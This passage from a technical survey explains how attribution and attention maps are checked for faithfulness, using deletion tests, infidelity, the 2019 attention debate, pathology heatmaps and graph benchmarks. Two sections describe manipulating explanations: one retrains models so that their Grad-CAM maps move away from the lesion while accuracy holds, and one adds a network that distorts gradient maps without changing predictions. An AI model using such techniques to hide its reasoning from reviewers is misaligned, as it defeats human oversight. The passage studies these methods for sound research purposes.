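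A map with graded scores has to be cut off somewhere to produce R. DeYoung and colleagues took the top k words and set k to the average length of the human annotations in each dataset, so the annotators had some influence even on this check. They avoided that influence in a second version, which averages over several cut-offs. This is the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC), adapted from a procedure that Samek and colleagues had designed for images:

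AOPC = 1/(K + 1) · Σₖ [ s(x) − s(x without the top k groups) ], for k = 0, …, K

A higher AOPC is better. In the X-ray example, AOPC is the starting score of 0.90 minus the mean deletion score, so it ranks maps in the same order as deletion.

These measures use a map only to rank or select parts. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, proposed one that also uses the size of the scores. If φ is the map and I is a random change to the input, the map predicts a fall in the model's output of I·φ, which is the change in each feature times that feature's score, added up. Infidelity is the average squared gap between this prediction and the actual fall:

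infidelity = E[ ( I·φ − ( f(x) − f(x − I) ) )² ]

In the following results for the X-ray model, R is the top region, and infidelity is averaged over removing each region on its own.

| Measure | Better when | Map 1 | Map 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | high | 0.15 | 0.70 |
| Sufficiency | low | 0.70 | 0.15 |
| AOPC | high | 0.54 | 0.65 |
| Infidelity | low | 0.141 | 0.003 |

Infidelity is stricter than the other measures, which can be a weakness. If Map 2's scores were all twice as large, the picture would look the same and the deletion test would give the same result, but infidelity would rise to 0.148, slightly worse than Map 1's. Many methods produce scores in arbitrary units, so researchers have to rescale the maps before comparing their infidelity.

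The choice of I also largely determines which method scores best. Yeh and colleagues prove that several existing methods minimise infidelity, each for a different kind of change. The gradient is the best possible map for tiny changes to one feature at a time. If the change removes one feature completely, the best map corresponds to occlusion. A particular weighting of larger groups of features gives Shapley values, a way of dividing credit that comes from game theory. For images, Yeh and colleagues suggest removing square patches, since removing scattered pixels loses little information.

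Shanklin and colleagues prove that any two of comprehensiveness, sufficiency and infidelity can rank a pair of explanations in opposite orders. They attribute this to missing information about what an explanation means. Someone who highlights four words may mean that the prediction depends on them or that they are enough to produce it. Suppose the X-ray model scored 0.90 whenever the image contained either the lesion or the marker. The marker would then have a perfect sufficiency of 0, since it produces the full score by itself. Its comprehensiveness would also be 0, as bad as an irrelevant region's, because the lesion would keep the score at 0.90 after the marker was removed.

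Results from DeYoung and colleagues show a conflict of this kind in practice. In FEVER, one of their datasets, a model must judge whether a text supports or refutes a factual claim. Ranking words by simple gradients gave a comprehensiveness of 0.059, better than the 0.034 of a random ranking, but a sufficiency of 0.136, worse than the random ranking's 0.122. LIME clearly beat both, with a comprehensiveness of 0.212 and a sufficiency of 0.014. So a good map may pass both tests, but a researcher can make a mediocre one look better or worse than chance by choosing the measure. Shanklin and colleagues think the choice should depend on the purpose of the explanation. In the shortcut case, a hospital that wants to know whether the diagnosis would stay the same without the marker needs comprehensiveness.

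### Which class to follow

Each of these measures needs a score for some class. Petsiuk and colleagues and DeYoung and colleagues use the class that the model predicted for the full input, even when the model predicts a different class for the altered input. But Xu and colleagues describe one implementation that usually uses the labelled class, which is the one a person marked as correct, and another that uses accuracy, the share of altered inputs that the model still classifies correctly. *TimeREISE* (2022), a paper on time series, also computes its deletion and insertion scores from accuracy.

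The predicted and labelled classes differ only when the model is wrong, and using the labelled class can then reverse the result. For example, a healthy patient's X-ray shows the hospital marker and no lesion. The invented model wrongly gives disease a score of 0.75 and health a score of 0.25, entirely because of the marker. The table gives mean deletion scores for one map that ranks the marker first and another that ranks it last. For accuracy, the model counts as predicting disease whenever its disease score is above 0.5.

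| What the test follows | Marker ranked first | Marker ranked last | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted class (disease) | 0.19 | 0.61 | marker first |
| Labelled class (healthy) | 0.81 | 0.39 | marker last |
| Accuracy | 0.80 | 0.20 | marker last |

Removing the marker corrects the mistake, so the score for "healthy" rises from 0.25 to 0.95. If the test counts only a fall in that score as success, it gives a poor grade to a map that correctly identified the cause of the error. Tracking the score for the human label makes the check depend on human labels, which it was meant to avoid, and the results are least reliable on the inputs where an explanation would be most useful.

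Following the score for the labelled class is reasonable if the map also explains that class. For example, a developer who wants to know which parts of an image support "healthy" should follow the score for "healthy". Xu and colleagues similarly say that the class should depend on the kind of map. It is a mistake to draw a map for one class and score it on another. How much this matters depends on how often the model is wrong. The average will hardly change for a classifier that is nearly always right, but the breast MRI classifier of Poolpol and colleagues was wrong 43% of the time.

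Some researchers avoid the problem by testing only inputs that the model got right. The labels then can't reverse the result, but they still determine which inputs are tested, and the evaluation leaves out the model's errors, as many annotation-based checks do.

### Maps for models that answer questions

*AnswerMap* (2026) applies prediction-based checks to vision-language models, which take an image and a question and answer in words. It also introduces a new kind of map. The method cuts the image into, say, eight horizontal and eight vertical bands and shows each band to the model on its own, asking whether the thing in question is in that band. It reads off the probability of "yes" for each. The value of a cell in the map is then

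M(i, j) = p(row i) × p(column j).

If the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 for a row and 0.8 for a column, the cell where they cross gets the product, 0.72. A map of 64 cells takes 16 runs of the model, compared with 65 for occlusion. The method needs only the model's output probabilities, so it also works on closed models such as GPT-6-sol. Its main flaw is that when two matching objects are in different rows and columns, the two empty cells where one object's row crosses the other's column also get high scores.

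The paper tests the map in two ways. In the agreement test, the model also has to point at the object, and the score is the chance that the map ranks the cell containing that point above a random cell. In the deletion test, the researchers grey out the eight cells that the map ranks highest, ask the question again, and count how often the answer changes among questions the model had answered correctly. The results below are for Qwen3-VL-4B, a small open model. T-MM combines attention with gradients across layers, and TAM traces a generated word back to parts of the image.

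| Method | Agreement with the model's point | Answers changed: text in images | Answers changed: objects and relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AnswerMap | 0.824 | 53.4% | 22.4% |
| Occlusion | 0.649 | 48.8% | 18.2% |
| T-MM | 0.656 | 36.8% | 17.1% |
| TAM | 0.693 | 33.2% | 8.8% |
| Attention, best layer | 0.380 | 18.8% | 3.0% |
| Attention, last layer | 0.464 | 18.3% | 4.2% |
| Attention rollout | 0.457 | 9.5% | 3.4% |
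| Random map or region | 0.486 | 8.2% | 4.5% |

The deletion results are good evidence that AnswerMap finds regions the answers depend on. Greying out its region changed answers about six times as often as greying out a random region for questions about text in images, and five times as often for questions about objects and relations. Blurring the region instead gave almost the same figure on the text questions. AnswerMap's advantage over occlusion is less certain. On three other models, it changed only 0.4 to 0.8 percentage points more answers than occlusion did, so its main advantage there is that it needs a quarter as many runs.

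The agreement test is weaker evidence of faithfulness. The model's own point may be a poor reference. Lingshu-7B, a medical model, placed its point inside the correct box only 46.7% of the time, while the location computed from its AnswerMap was correct 57.7% of the time. More importantly, both the map and the point come from asking the model where something is. If a model says "cow" because of the grass, it may still point to the cow when asked to, and the band containing the cow will still get a "yes". The map and the point would then agree even though the map missed the shortcut. The map doesn't get its locations from the question alone, though, because agreement fell to about chance when the method was given a blank image or the wrong image.

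Prediction-based checks work even when an object is absent from the image and an annotator has nothing to mark. In a separate experiment, the researchers asked the model whether various objects were present in photographs. It output "yes" 4,006 times, and in 223 of those cases the object wasn't there. In the deletion test, greying out the map's region changed 69.5% of these false answers, compared with 11.2% for a random region, so something in the mapped regions was evidently leading the model to output "yes".

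### Controls that ignore the model

A fall in the score means little without a baseline, because removing almost any large part of an image will affect a classifier's output. For this reason, DeYoung and colleagues report scores for random word orders, and *A general approach to compute the relevance of middle-level input features* (2020) plots its AOPC curves relative to a random order of removal. Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues (2026) turned the comparison into a rule in *Explaining AI-Image Detection*. They built a detector for AI-generated photographs in online shop reviews and wanted to know whether a map could justify its decisions. Annotations are of limited use here, because the traces of AI generation are often spread over the whole image rather than confined to an object.

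The rule accepts a map as an explanation only if removing its top-ranked regions changes the detector's score more than removing those of the best model-blind control, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference lies above zero. The controls were random noise, a blob at the centre of the image, and a map of the image's edges. In the deletion results, the best control was random noise.

They tested 17 maps against it on 200 photographs with a local AI edit and on 60 fully generated images. Twelve of the 17 beat the random map on the edited images and eight did on the generated ones. Two of the 17, the centre blob and the edge map, are not actual methods and never beat it, so the actual methods had 12 and 8 successes out of 15. The table shows some of the results. The first two columns of numbers give each map's advantage over the random map in AOPC, with an asterisk where the confidence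 interval excludes zero. The last column gives the map's overlap with the region that the editing tool was asked to change, measured by average precision over pixels.

| Map | Edited images | Generated images | Overlap with the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | +0.176* | +0.113* | 0.256 |
| Attention rollout | +0.159* | +0.078* | 0.360 |
| Region ensemble (their own) | +0.155* | +0.059* | 0.466 |
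| Integrated Gradients | +0.119* | +0.069* | 0.180 |
| Grad-CAM | +0.006 | −0.042* | 0.112 |
| Centre blob | +0.037 | −0.058* | 0.462 |
| Edge map | +0.015 | −0.037 | 0.380 |
| Random map | 0 | 0 | 0.170 |

The centre blob, a control that contains no information about the detector, overlaps the edited region almost as well as the best method and far better than occlusion. The edge map, the other control, had the highest pointing-game score among maps available for all 200 photographs. In the deletion test, neither control did better than random noise, and the centre blob did worse on generated images. Here the prediction-based check ruled out maps that someone relying on overlap scores would have chosen. However, the edited regions are a rough standard because the tools also changed pixels outside them.

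The result also depended on the detector. Kuturin and colleagues first ran the comparison on an earlier version, which called 96 of 100 edited photographs real, and found no advantage over the random map for any method. That detector's score was low and almost constant, so removing any region barely changed it. A researcher who had tested only this version might have concluded that the maps were worthless, but most of them passed on the later one. Kuturin and colleagues therefore treat a failure as a lack of evidence for a map rather than as evidence that the map is uninformative.

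A pass is also limited evidence. They filled every deleted region with blur. On the earlier detector, switching to the average colour reversed the sign of the advantage for their own region-based maps, and they did not repeat this comparison on the later detector. Some passes were also narrow. Two of the twelve successful maps on edited images had advantages of only 0.045 and 0.051, slightly above the centre blob's 0.037, which was too uncertain to count.

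The X-ray example shows why beating a random map is a weak test. A random map of that prediction has a deletion score of 0.475, averaged over all possible orders of removal. Map 1 scores 0.36, so over many such images it would easily beat a random map, even though it gives the lesion more than three times the weight of the marker and the model's actual weighting is nearly the opposite. Only the comparison with Map 2 reveals the error, and a researcher can make that comparison only if some method has produced Map 2.

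## How attention weights fare under each check

Attention weights need checking even though the model computes them and uses them to produce its answer. Other maps are estimates that a researcher makes from outside the model, but an attention weight only sets how much of a position's content goes into a weighted sum. The effect of that content on the output depends on the rest of the network, so a position can have a large weight and hardly any effect.

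### What an attention weight measures

The early debate concerned text classifiers with three stages. An encoder turns the word at each position t into a list of numbers hₜ. An attention layer gives each position a weight αₜ, and the weights add up to 1. The last stage takes the weighted average of the lists, multiplies it by its own coefficients θ, and turns the result into a probability:

probability = σ( Σₜ αₜ (θ · hₜ) ),

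where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Each position therefore contributes its weight times θ · hₜ, and an attention map shows only the weight. Here are invented numbers for a four-word film review, where a negative contribution counts towards a negative verdict.

| Word | Weight αₜ | Effect θ · hₜ | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| acting | 0.60 | 0.1 | 0.06 |
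| was | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| dull | 0.30 | −4.0 | −1.20 |

The total is −1.14, which gives a probability of 0.24 that the review is positive. The attention weight is highest on "acting", at twice the weight of "dull", yet "dull" accounts for almost all of the prediction.

A second complication is that many encoders are recurrent, meaning they process the text word by word and carry information from one word to the next. The list at the position of "acting" may therefore also contain information about "dull", so a weight on that position is not simply a weight on the word "acting".

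### The debate of 2019

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested whether attention weights agree with other measures of a word's importance, and whether different weights lead to different predictions. Both should hold if attention weights explain predictions.

The first test compared attention weights with two other measures. Leave-one-out deletes a word, runs the whole model again and records how much the output changes. The second measure is the gradient for each word, with the attention weights held fixed. The table shows how well each measure's ranking of the words agreed with the ranking by attention, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. Ranges cover the two classes.

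| Task | Leave-one-out, recurrent encoder | Gradient, recurrent encoder | Gradient, word-by-word encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.30–0.31 | 0.37 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Hockey or baseball | 0.05–0.14 | 0.08–0.13 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Diabetes in hospital notes | 0.38–0.44 | 0.38–0.47 | 0.68 |
| Questions about news | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.48 |

Attention weights agreed only weakly with gradients and leave-one-out scores when the encoder was recurrent, and much better when it processed each word separately. This suggests that much of the disagreement arises because the recurrent encoder mixes information across words. On nearly every dataset, gradients and leave-one-out agreed with each other considerably better than either did with attention. Jain and Wallace acknowledge that unimportant words add noise to such rankings, but that noise should have reduced the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out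 as well.

The second test in "Attention is not Explanation" changed only the attention weights, leaving the text and the trained network alone. Jain and Wallace shuffled the weights at random. They also searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that moved a text classifier's output by no more than 0.01. In one negative film review, the original weights were highest on "waste" and the new ones on "was", while the probability of a positive review stayed at 0.01. They found very different weights within this limit for many texts. The main exception was the notes of patients whom the model classed as diabetic. A few words in those notes probably indicate the diagnosis, and moving the weights off them changed the prediction.

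Jain and Wallace argue that "waste" and "was" cannot both be responsible for the same output, but this doesn't quite follow. If the encoder had spread the information from "waste" so evenly that θ · hₜ was −4.6 at every position, any set of weights would give a probability of 0.01, but deleting "waste" from the text could still reverse the prediction. The tolerance is also loose for a confident prediction, since any total below about −3.9 keeps the output within 0.01 of the original. The search does show that a heatmap peaking on "waste" doesn't prove that the output depended on that peak.

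Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested a weaker claim, that the weights rank the positions by their importance to the last stage, whatever the encoder had done before. They set a weight to zero, rescaled the others to add to 1, and checked whether the model's decision changed. In the invented review, zeroing the weight on "acting" leaves the decision negative, while zeroing the weight on "dull" raises the probability of a positive review to 0.52 and flips the decision.

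Several of the models tested took a weighted average over sentences, usually ten or fewer. On four datasets of reviews and questions, zeroing the sentence with the highest weight changed the model's decision in at most about 14% of texts, though this was still far more often than zeroing a random sentence did. The low rate is only partly evidence against the attention weights, because several sentences in a text may each be enough to settle its topic.

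Serrano and Smith therefore also removed positions one by one, in order of attention weight, until the decision flipped. This often took fewer removals than a random order. But for every model with an encoder that mixes information between words, a gradient ranking needed fewer removals than attention on at least 1.6 times as many texts as the reverse. Without such an encoder, attention did about as well as gradients or better. Serrano and Smith call attention a noisy predictor of importance, which seems a fair reading of both papers' results.

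Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlations but rejected the search for alternative weights, because Jain and Wallace had chosen new weights separately for each text without showing that any trained model would produce them. Many sets of weights give the same answer, which is unsurprising when an average film review has 179 words and the model outputs a single number. Wiegreffe and Pinter also pointed out that an explanation need not be the only possible one.

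"Attention is not not Explanation" first tests whether the tasks need attention at all, by training models whose weights are always equal. On two sets of news articles, this barely lowered the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. On one of them it fell from 0.964 to 0.960. When equal weights do nearly as well, alternative weights are easy to find and mean little. On the diabetes notes the score fell from 0.775 to 0.706, so learned attention weights helped somewhat there.

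They then trained an adversary, a complete second model that had to match the first model's outputs on all texts while making its attention weights as different as possible. For film reviews, the adversary was as accurate as the original, and its weights differed by an average of 0.41 out of a maximum of 0.69. A trained model can therefore have weights this different, although the text-by-text search had found much larger differences for the same deviation in outputs. Even this doesn't prove the original map wrong, because two networks with the same outputs may work differently inside, and each attention map could be accurate about its own network.

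Wiegreffe and Pinter's last test gave the weights to a simpler network that processes each word separately. On film reviews, the network reached an F1 of 0.905 with the original model's weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with an adversary's. Wiegreffe and Pinter take this as a sign that the original weights are meaningful. The weights are meaningful in that they pick out words that are informative about the label, but the test scores the network against the correct labels, so it doesn't show that the original model relied on those words.

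Much of the disagreement comes from the fact that these experiments change different things.

| Experiment | What the researchers change | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | One word of the input | Whether words with high weights matter to the output |
| Shuffled or searched weights | The weights, text by text | Whether the output needs these particular weights |
| Zeroed weights | One or more weights | Whether the last stage needs the positions with high weights |
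| Equal weights | The model, through new training | Whether the task needs attention at all |
| Adversary | The model, through new training | Whether a working model could have a very different map |

Only leave-one-out alters the input, as an ordinary prediction-based check does. A developer who wants to know which words mattered should rely on it most, because the experiments on attention weights deal with positions where the encoder has already mixed information from different words. How well attention weights explain a model also varies with the task. *Attention, please! A survey of Neural Attention Models in Deep Learning* (2021) describes a study in which they were essential to explaining models that work on pairs of texts.

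### Attention trained to match human marks

Researchers can also train attention weights to be closer to what people would mark. In *Fine-grained Sentiment Analysis with Faithful Attention*, Zhong, Shao and McKeown (2019) did this with a model that judges how one party in a sentence feels about, or affects, another. They added a training penalty that grows as the attention weights depart from an even spread over the words annotators had marked. In "Socialized medicine will hurt Medicare", annotators would mark "hurt" as the key word, but the model trained without the penalty put its attention on "Medicare".

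They then applied both kinds of check. For the prediction-based check, they masked each word in turn and identified the most influential word as the one whose masking lowered the model's confidence most. They then went through the words from highest to lowest attention and counted how many they had to inspect before reaching that word.

On the first dataset, which concerns whether one thing is good or bad for another, training improved all three measures. Where the model was right, the number of words to inspect fell from 8.46 to 2.02. The number of words to inspect before finding one that annotators had marked fell from 8.00 to 1.55. Accuracy at telling good from bad effects rose from 80.4% to 88.7%.

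On the second dataset, opinions in news text, the two checks gave conflicting results. Accuracy rose from 62.4% to 68.7%, and crowd workers found the trained attention a sensible explanation 93.3% of the time, against 87.9% for ordinary attention. When they preferred one, they chose the trained attention about twice as often. Yet it still took an average of 16.98 words to reach the most influential word in the attention ranking, and the words ranked above it held 0.688 of the total attention. Zhong and colleagues describe this as worse than a random baseline.

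The ranking is clearly poor, but the comparison with chance is doubtful. The only baseline given as a figure is 0.5 of the total attention, which is too strict when a few words hold most of the attention. If the top word in a sentence has a weight of 0.7 and the influential word comes second, the score is 0.7, which counts as "worse than random" even though the search checked only two words.

Zhong and colleagues suspect that the annotations explain the difference between the datasets. The marked phrases averaged fewer than two words in the first dataset and more than four in the second. The phrases in the second included words the model may not need, such as "over" in "dissatisfaction over". This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it by shortening the phrases.

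Someone who puts plausibility first would choose the trained attention on both datasets. But the best reason to trust overlap with annotations is that the map and the annotations come from independent sources, and the training removes that independence. Once a model has learned to put its weights on words that annotators marked, high overlap shows mainly that the training worked.

### Attention heatmaps on pathology slides

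A digitised tissue slide can have ten billion pixels, too many for a network to process at once, and outlining every tumour by hand is expensive. Researchers therefore cut each slide into thousands of patches and train a model on a single label per slide, such as "tumour" or "no tumour". The model gives every patch an attention weight and classifies the weighted average. Colouring the patches by these weights, which the model has already computed, produces a heatmap.

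Lu, Williamson and colleagues (2020), in *Data Efficient and Weakly Supervised Computational Pathology on Whole Slide Images*, showed attention heatmaps beside pathologists' outlines for kidney cancer, lung cancer and breast cancer that had spread to lymph nodes. The brightest patches generally showed tumour, and the heatmaps often followed its edge. Lu and colleagues did not train the models on the outlines, so this agreement is independent, unlike that of the newly trained attention of Zhong and colleagues. It is fairly good evidence that the models used the tumour, though the comparison uses selected slides and has no overlap scores. Lu and colleagues warn against treating the heatmaps as exact outlines, because each score is relative to the other patches on the slide.

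This relative scale makes some patch look suspicious even when all the tissue is healthy. Many heatmaps rescale the weights so that the lowest on each slide becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. If a slide has 1,000 patches with nearly equal weights, between 0.0009 and 0.0011, the heatmap will still run from the darkest colour to the brightest.

In *DTFD-MIL*, Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2022) proposed showing a prediction for each patch instead. They adapted Grad-CAM to combine a patch's attention weight with the effect of its content on the class score. If the last stage of the model is linear, the result for patch k is its weight times w · hₖ, where w holds the coefficients for the class. This is the same product used for the contributions in the film review. A patch with a high weight can then count towards "tumour", towards "no tumour" or towards neither.

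On regions from five lymph-node slides, the patch predictions matched the pathologists' outlines better than the attention heatmaps did. On slides without tumour, the attention heatmaps always had strongly highlighted areas, most of which the patch predictions correctly marked as negative. These highlights are not necessarily mistakes by the model, since a high weight may fall on tissue that supports "no tumour", and the rescaling always produces a bright spot. But a pathologist would probably read them as suspected cancer.

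Zhang, Meng and colleagues made this small comparison by eye. They left patches with a predicted probability near 0.5 out of the second heatmap, which makes it look cleaner. They checked only against outlines and did not remove patches to see whether the slide's score changed. The formula is a better argument for patch predictions, because it includes the effect that attention weights leave out.

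Li and Su (2026), in *Spatial Blindness in Whole-Slide Multiple Instance Learning*, measured the overlap for slides from the same collection. They used the Dice score, which is twice the shared area divided by the sum of the two areas, and a score for the share of tumours found at fixed false-alarm rates. A basic attention model scored 0.412 on Dice and 0.395 on tumours found. TransMIL, a transformer, had the lowest Dice score of eight models (0.103) but the second-highest share of tumours found (0.487).

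TransMIL's highlights probably cover only small parts of the tumours. They may still accurately show what the model uses, because one patch of tumour is enough to make a slide positive and training gives the model no reason to use the rest. If so, low overlap with the tumour outline is a poor reason to reject the map, as with the enlarged hearts on chest X-rays.

Li and Su also shuffled the positions of the patches in each slide while keeping all the patches, and the AUC of TransMIL on prostate slides fell only from 0.929 to 0.927. This suggests that the model mostly used the appearance of individual patches, which no heatmap of this kind could reveal. Prostate grading depends on how cells form glands, so a pathologist who sees a bright gland on the heatmap may assume that the model used its structure.

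### Attention in newer models

The models of 2019 had one or two attention layers. Current language models have dozens, each with many sets of weights, and information can also bypass the attention weights as it moves from layer to layer. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (Dangal and Shakya, 2026) tested whether attention matters in four small language models by adding a bonus to the attention scores of articles, prepositions and punctuation marks in every layer. Earlier work had suggested that these tokens help a model keep track of context.

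At the highest setting, the words received 16% to 24% more attention at a distance of five tokens. Predictions did not improve in two of the models. A third showed early signs of harm, and in the fourth, OPT-1.3B, gains and losses roughly cancelled out. However, replacing prepositions in OPT-1.3B's input text damaged predictions more than replacing the same number of other words at 76% of the distances tested. Prepositions therefore seem to matter for that model's predictions, but giving them more attention does not improve those predictions overall.

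Dangal and Shakya conclude that these words contribute through the information stored at their positions rather than through the attention they receive. This goes somewhat further than the experiment supports, because they did not confirm that attention also rose at the longer distances where they measured its effects, and a model may already give a word as much attention as it can use. The result is better evidence against the assumption that attention tracks importance, which some software relies on when it saves memory by discarding words that have received little attention.

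The evidence is mixed for models that combine images and text. In the AnswerMap tests, attention beat random regions on questions about text in images but not on questions about objects. Nobody has settled whether attention is faithful in general, and there may be no general answer. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis that covers several kinds of explanation, calls faithfulness an "open validation problem" because the available tests rest on different assumptions and their results can change with the task and the model.

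## Whether disagreement with annotations is the fault of the map or the model

When an attribution map misses the region that experts marked, either the map is wrong about the model or the model relied on something else. Akhavan Rahnama (2023), in *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations and How to Tackle It*, calls this uncertainty the blame problem.

High overlap is certain only if the model uses the marked evidence and the map shows what the model uses. Unless the outlines are rough, low overlap means that at least one of these conditions has failed, but the score doesn't show which. The table doesn't account for rough outlines, which can lower the score even when both conditions hold.

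| | The map shows what the model used | The map is wrong about the model |
|---|---|---|
| The model used the marked evidence | High overlap | Usually low overlap |
| The model used something else | Low overlap | Low or high, depending on where the map falls |

Both maps of the invented X-ray model belong in the bottom row because the model relied mainly on the hospital marker. Map 2 belongs on the left and Map 1 on the right.

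The meaning of an overlap score depends on how often the model fails to use the lesion and how often the map fails. Suppose the model uses the lesion in 80% of X-rays, the attribution method independently works on 80% of them, and a failed map falls on the lesion one time in four. Overlap is then low for 31% of the images. The model alone is the cause in about half of these, the map alone in 39%, and both in the rest. High overlap is more informative, since the model uses the lesion and the map works in 93% of such cases. But if failed maps always fall on the lesion, perhaps because it is the most conspicuous thing in the picture, that figure drops to 76%.

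### Moving the maps without losing accuracy

Baniecki, Chrabaszcz and colleagues (2023), in *Be Careful When Evaluating Explanations Regarding Ground Truth*, showed how much overlap can change when only the model changes. They trained a standard convolutional network, DenseNet-121, to detect chest conditions on X-rays from Stanford. They then retrained it on 668 X-rays with radiologists' masks, using a penalty with two parts:

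penalty = classification error + α · (mean squared difference between the Grad-CAM map and the mask)

They set α to 1, which pushed the maps into the masks. For a second version, they inverted the masks, which pushed the maps out of the original masks. The table shows the results on separate images for atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue) and enlarged cardiomediastinum (a widening of the area around the heart and large vessels).

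| Network | Atelectasis: AUC | Atelectasis: hit rate | Enlarged cardiomediastinum: AUC | Enlarged cardiomediastinum: hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.84 | 0.11 | 0.83 | 0.36 |
| Maps pushed into the masks | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Maps pushed out of the masks | 0.83 | 0.03 | 0.87 | 0.00 |

Every row uses Grad-CAM, yet the method would have looked useless in a benchmark that used only the last network and excellent in one that used only the second. Baniecki and colleagues conclude that such benchmarks mainly measure the quality of the model, and that researchers should score the model and the method together. They criticize the chest X-ray benchmark of Saporta and colleagues for this reason.

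Each network was trained only once, but the differences in hit rate are far too large to be chance. The rise in AUC for enlarged cardiomediastinum probably has nothing to do with the maps, since it was the same in both directions. The condition was present in only about 3% of the original training images but in 45% of the images used for retraining, so both networks had a much better chance to learn it.

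Retraining does not always move maps this easily. In a larger experiment, Baniecki and colleagues combined three kinds of network with four other attribution methods. The share of the map inside the mask differed on average by at most 0.174 between models retrained to push maps into the mask and models retrained to push them out. For one method, there was almost no difference. The combination with the largest difference had nearly equal AUCs (0.724 and 0.723), but another combination had an AUC of 0.759 with maps pushed in and 0.605 with maps pushed out.

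### Did the reasoning change, or only the maps?

Baniecki and colleagues' conclusion holds if the retrained networks rely on different parts of the X-ray. But retraining may have changed only the maps, which is possible because of how Grad-CAM works. To compute a class score, DenseNet-121 in its usual form averages each of its last grids over all cells and takes a weighted sum of the averages. Grad-CAM combines the grids using the same weights, up to a constant factor. Before it sets negative values to zero, the cells of the map therefore add up to the class score, apart from constants.

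Suppose four cells contribute 3, 0, 0 and 0 to the original network's score, with the 3 at the lesion. In a retrained network, they could contribute 0, 0, 0 and 3, with the 3 in a corner. The score is the same, but the peak of the map has moved to the corner. The corner cell may still hold information about the lesion, because each cell this deep in the network draws on a large part of the picture.

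*Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, by Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021), describes an attack with a similar effect on gradient maps of text. The attackers add a second network that gives every class the same score, so the predictions don't change. This network's gradients are large for words the attackers choose, which distorts the map.

Ju and colleagues also provide evidence that a model's reasoning can change while its answers stay the same. They trained a select-then-classify model, like those that Jacovi and Goldberg examined, to judge sentences from film reviews by about 20% of their words. They then replaced 10% of the words with near-synonyms, searching for replacements that changed the selection but not the answer. For 31.8% of the sentences, they found a version in which the new selection shared no word with the old one. When they replaced 20% of the words, the figure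 was 50.5%. As with the earlier models, however, the answers may have depended on more than the selected words.

Similar AUCs are therefore compatible with both explanations of the X-ray results. Covering the outlined lesion and comparing how far the score falls in each network would be a fairly direct test. If the retraining changed what the networks rely on, the score should fall most in the network whose maps were pushed into the outline and least in the one whose maps were pushed out of it. If it falls equally in all three, probably only the maps changed. Occlusion maps would also be useful, because the retraining did not target them, as would X-rays from another hospital, where cues outside the lesion are likely to differ. Baniecki and colleagues compared the networks' predictions by AUC and mutual information, which measure how well the predictions fit the labels and so cannot distinguish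 between the two explanations.

The answer matters for their main claim. If the networks still rely on the same evidence, Grad-CAM is wrong about at least one of them, and the change in overlap comes from the map rather than the networks.

### A reading test without the question

An experiment by Ju and colleagues on RACE, a collection of reading-comprehension tests, gives a clearer case of a model that works differently from people. Each item has a passage, a question and several possible answers. Ju and colleagues trained BERT, a language model, on the complete items, and it answered 65.7% correctly. They then replaced every question with an empty string and ran the same model again.

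Without the question, the model kept 64.0% of its answers, including 68.4% of the correct ones and 55.4% of the wrong ones. So at least 45% of all its answers were still correct, whereas guessing among four options would give 25%. In most cases where the answer stayed the same, the model's confidence in it fell by less than 0.1.

A person asked to mark the important words in such an item would almost certainly mark some in the question. For many of these items, a map that gives the question little weight may accurately reflect how the model chose its answer, yet a check against annotations would penalise it. The experiment doesn't prove that the model ignored the question when it was present, since the passage and options might have been enough to produce the same answer without it. The model also changed 36% of its answers, so the question evidently mattered for many items.

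Ju and colleagues conclude that researchers shouldn't use annotations to score attribution methods at all, but they accept that agreement between maps and independently made annotations is some evidence about the model. Their experiment supports the narrower conclusion that low overlap is no reason to reject a map until someone has checked whether the model needs the annotated evidence.

### Planted answers that the network does not need

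The same problem arises when the person who built the data supplies the marks. A graph neural network takes as input a set of nodes joined by edges, such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule, and an attribution map scores each node or edge. To test such maps, researchers often attach a small pattern, called a motif, to a larger random graph and let the motif determine the label. They then treat the motif as the correct explanation. According to Tortorella (2025), this is still the typical way to evaluate maps for graph networks.

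Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer (2021), in *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong*, argued that the network may not use the motif, or may need only part of it. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) summarises several of the problems they identified:

- A network that has to tell motif A from motif B may answer "A" by default and look only for B. A map then has no reason to highlight A.
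- Part of the motif may be enough for the right answer, so an accurate map may leave out the rest.
- A trivial rule, such as highlighting the nearest neighbours of a node, may match the motif without revealing anything about the network.

An accurate map scores badly in the first two cases, and an uninformative map scores well in the third. Faber and colleagues designed three new datasets to avoid these problems.

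*DT+GNN* (2022) gives an actual example of a model using one class as its default answer. It uses a graph network built from decision trees, which makes the learned rules readable. The task was to tell graphs containing a house-shaped motif from graphs containing a cycle. The network learned to recognize only the house and classified everything else as a cycle. It therefore predicts "cycle" because there is no house, and no set of highlighted edges can show that. A map scored against the edges of the cycle would fail however accurately it reflected the model.

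*Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* (Himmelhuber, Joblin and colleagues, 2021) studied the second problem with a common test in which 80 houses are attached to a random graph of 300 nodes. Each house has five nodes and six edges, four forming a square and two forming the roof. The network must classify each node as the top, shoulder or bottom of a house, or as outside any house. For shoulder nodes, the whole house was enough for a correct classification in nearly all cases, but so was the square alone or the triangle under the roof.

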